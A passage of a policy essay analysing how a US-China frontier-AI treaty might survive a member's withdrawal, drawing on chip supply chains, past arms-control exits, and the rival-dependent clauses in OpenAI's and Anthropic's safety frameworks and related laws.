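If the United States left, China would have little reason to remain and no quick way to catch up. By the time China finished its first training run on five sites, the American site could have completed three runs and almost a fourth. China's model might also be weaker. If the seven-month gap came entirely from methods that improve threefold a year, Chinese developers would need nearly twice the computing power to match the American result. Several years under a common cap might have closed the gap in methods before anyone left.

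China could start building a new data centre on the day of the American announcement. At the record pace of about four months, the building could be ready before China's own notice period ended. But China would still need chips to fill it. In the middle of a dispute, it would have to try to buy them from the United States and its allies or make them itself.

China's exit would leave the United States more time. In the table, the United States finishes first even though it leaves second. If China could use only one site, the American government could spend a year trying to bring China back before giving notice and still finish about three weeks ahead. If China linked five sites, the United States would have to give notice within about seven weeks to finish first. If China secretly had 100,000 chips that it could use together, it would finish at month 5, before an American run could start.

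If the American government did not know which case it faced, it would probably prepare for the worst one and leave the agreement at once. Reliable counts of Chinese chips would therefore be valuable even after China announced its exit, because they could give the United States the confidence to wait.

These timetables suggest different values for the two countries in the threshold formula. The United States would lose less by being left behind, perhaps 8 instead of 20, but it would also expect to do better in a race, so r might be 6 instead of 2. With these values, the United States would need a 78 percent chance that China would stay in order to stay itself, and China would need a 73 percent chance that the United States would. Better monitoring could lower China's threshold considerably, because most of it comes from the fear of falling behind. To lower the American threshold as much, the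 other members would have to make leaving less attractive.

### Who could put pressure on the United States?

The United States stopped other countries' trade with Iran by threatening foreign banks and companies that needed the American market. No other state could do this to the United States, because American banks do not depend on payments in yuan and few foreign companies would give up their American customers to keep their Chinese or European ones.

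The best substitute is control of the chip supply. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group that produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, describes how few companies make AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips use. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea acted together, they could cut off most of the supply of new chips to the United States.

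Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands probably would not cut off American developers' supply of new chips. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and the Netherlands is in NATO. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, which the US government could try to keep running. Even after a complete cut-off, American developers would still have the chips they already had. If those chips lost a fifth of their usefulness each year through failures and obsolescence, about half would remain after three years, and the first training run in the timetable takes only one month.

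China has shown that it can put pressure on Washington. After it widened its controls on rare earths in October 2025, the United States agreed within weeks to suspend one of its own export rules. But suspending a trade rule is a much smaller concession than giving up a lead in AI, and mineral controls would take months to slow a data centre already running.

The remaining members could also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, as the MIRI team proposes. Such a ban would hurt an American company that earned 40 percent of its revenue abroad. But European companies would lose access to the strongest models and would press their governments to lift the ban, much as exporters resisted European efforts to keep them in Iran. The team also wants members to forbid their citizens to fund, teach or equip prohibited research anywhere. This might discourage some people from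 moving to the departing country, but it would have little effect on those already working there.

If China left, the other members would control the chip supply chain. The MIRI team thinks no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies tried to stop it. Without China, the coalition would be weaker but would still include all the companies named above. However, the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it cannot threaten to cut off sales it already blocks. An agreement that allowed China to buy these chips would give the other members more influence over a later Chinese decision to leave.

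The MIRI team admits that countries with their own hardware may join the race if they are unsure that sabotage would stop a forbidden project. If the United States or China withdrew, the other would be in that position.

### Exits that ended agreements, and one that did not

A withdrawal does not always destroy an agreement.

| Agreement | Who left | Who remained | What happened to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
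| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan, by notice in December 1934 | The United States, Britain, France and Italy | Ended for everyone after 1936 |
| INF Treaty | The United States, in 2019 | Russia and three other former Soviet states | Ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea, in 2003 | About 190 states | Still in force |

Under the naval treaty's terms, Japan's notice ended it for every member. The American and British navies also would not stay within limits that Japan had rejected. According to Finke, several members had broken the treaty, or at least its spirit, before Japan gave notice. The INF Treaty was in practice a bargain between two countries over one kind of missile. After the American exit, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but it dropped that promise in August 2025.

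North Korea's withdrawal left the bargain among the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly intact. South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear from a North Korean bomb, had American protection and did not build their own. The withdrawal did not weaken Brazil's promise to Argentina. Finke notes that no other member has used the treaty's exit clause.

The JCPOA depended on American participation and failed after the United States left. An agreement to limit frontier AI would depend on the United States and China in the same way, so it would fail if either left, as the interwar naval treaties did after Japan's exit and the INF Treaty did after the American one. If a country with few AI chips left, the agreement could survive, as the NPT survived North Korea's exit, as long as the remaining members could stop that country from acquiring more chips.

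The naval case also suggests how the remaining members might keep part of an agreement. Britain, the United States and France signed a smaller treaty in London in 1936, with an "escalator" clause that let them build larger ships if an outsider did. In 1938 they used it to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clause did not prevent the race it was meant to manage, and the Second World War broke out the following year. An AI agreement could likewise let the remaining members raise their cap to match a training run they had confirmed in the departing state, while keeping their inspections and chip registers. They would lose the safety of the lower cap, but they would not have to choose between falling behind and having no agreement.

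A government that leaves a treaty can also expect less cooperation afterwards. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while the others remained. Schmidt compared how many of the departing state's other treaties were joined by the remaining members and by similar states outside the treaty. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that meant 339 ratifications instead of 368. Outsiders, who had not lost anything directly, did not change their behaviour.

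The damage was greater after prominent exits. It spread to treaties on other subjects only when the abandoned treaty concerned security or economics, and an AI agreement would concern both. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the data exclude states that stopped complying without formally withdrawing. Losing 29 ratifications over seven years would also matter little to a government that thinks it could win a race to superintelligence.

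Schmidt focused on first exits because earlier research had found that one withdrawal makes others more likely. That finding fits the threshold model, but later members may also leave for the same reason the first state did, not because it left.

### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

The same problem appears in AI companies' own safety policies, which set out how a company will test its most capable models and what safeguards those models need. OpenAI and Anthropic both now make some of their commitments depend on what their competitors do.

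OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than its rival's.

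Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to this clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The conditions offer some protection, since OpenAI cannot adopt a weaker standard without announcing it. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The clause also has no counterpart to snapback, because it does not require OpenAI to restore its old standard once the rival improves.

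Anthropic started from a stricter position. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic revised details of the policy twice in 2025. In March it added new danger thresholds but dropped its promise to design the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Neither revision mentioned competitors.

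The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The version that took effect in July 2026 contains three commitments tied to rivals. In these commitments, "highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of AI progress.

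| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for their safety | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
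| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case in which several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the table leaves out, but it does not promise one. One careless company would cancel the second commitment, which applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each independently had a 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be 66 percent.

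Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

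A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional from the start. The earlier policy read as unconditional, and Anthropic's employees had not said otherwise in conversation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. He also asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

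One company's pause would not stop the others, and an unconditional promise is worth little if nobody expects the company to keep it. But the original pledge was useful mainly because it did not depend on what rivals did. If every company waits for the others to adopt strong safeguards first, they may all wait indefinitely, even if each would prefer a safer industry.

Anthropic has since held back models without a rule that clearly required it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence that a company may restrain itself even when its rivals have not promised to do the same. But Anthropic paused only general release, which is a narrower step than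 stopping training, and it can end the pause whenever it likes.

Companies can also make the same promise together. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). If Meta, for example, abandoned the accord, it would risk bad publicity and the president's anger, but the other signatories would have no claim against it. They might also question why they should keep paying for audits that Meta had dropped.

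Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible for practices that are cheap to copy. A company is much less likely to copy a rival that delays a profitable model.

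### How a law could hold a company

A company can change its policy quickly. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Its board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, but the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Competitors and the public may therefore get no notice, while a state leaving an arms control treaty usually has to give several months' notice.

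Besides changing the notice period, a law that applied to every major developer in the country would prevent any of them from lawfully gaining by dropping its safeguards first. Each would therefore lose less by keeping its safeguards, which raises p and lowers s in the threshold formula. Penalties would lower r, and the company could not end its legal duty by a vote of its board.

Some laws already build on the companies' policies. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* can also be revised as the company's processes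 and the legal requirements change.

These laws can leave a company free to weaken its safety policy openly. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so it can be used against a company that secretly ignores its policy. But it leaves most of the framework's content to the developers. If the framework lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival does, the company can legally do so. It can also rewrite the framework, provided that it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

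The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If delaying a model by a month would cost a company $500 million in sales, the company would save money by releasing the model and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. A regulator with the power to block the release would not have to guess how large a fine would deter the company.

A stronger law would set the minimum safeguards itself. Amodei's proposal has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and government control over the pace of frontier development. Such a law could bind a company whether or not its rivals behaved well. Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that would apply to competitors with weaker safeguards, so legislators should judge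 the details on their merits. A national law can also weaken the rules if it replaces stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) made this objection to Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and thought that passing the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

National law can stop an American company from abandoning a safety rule, but the United States can repeal the rule, which would free every American developer from it at once. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore require each member to put the agreement's limits into national law and keep that law in force until the end of any notice period. They should treat a company's breach as its government's own only if the government refuses to act. If the government stops a developer's forbidden training run and punishes the company, the other members have no reason to leave.
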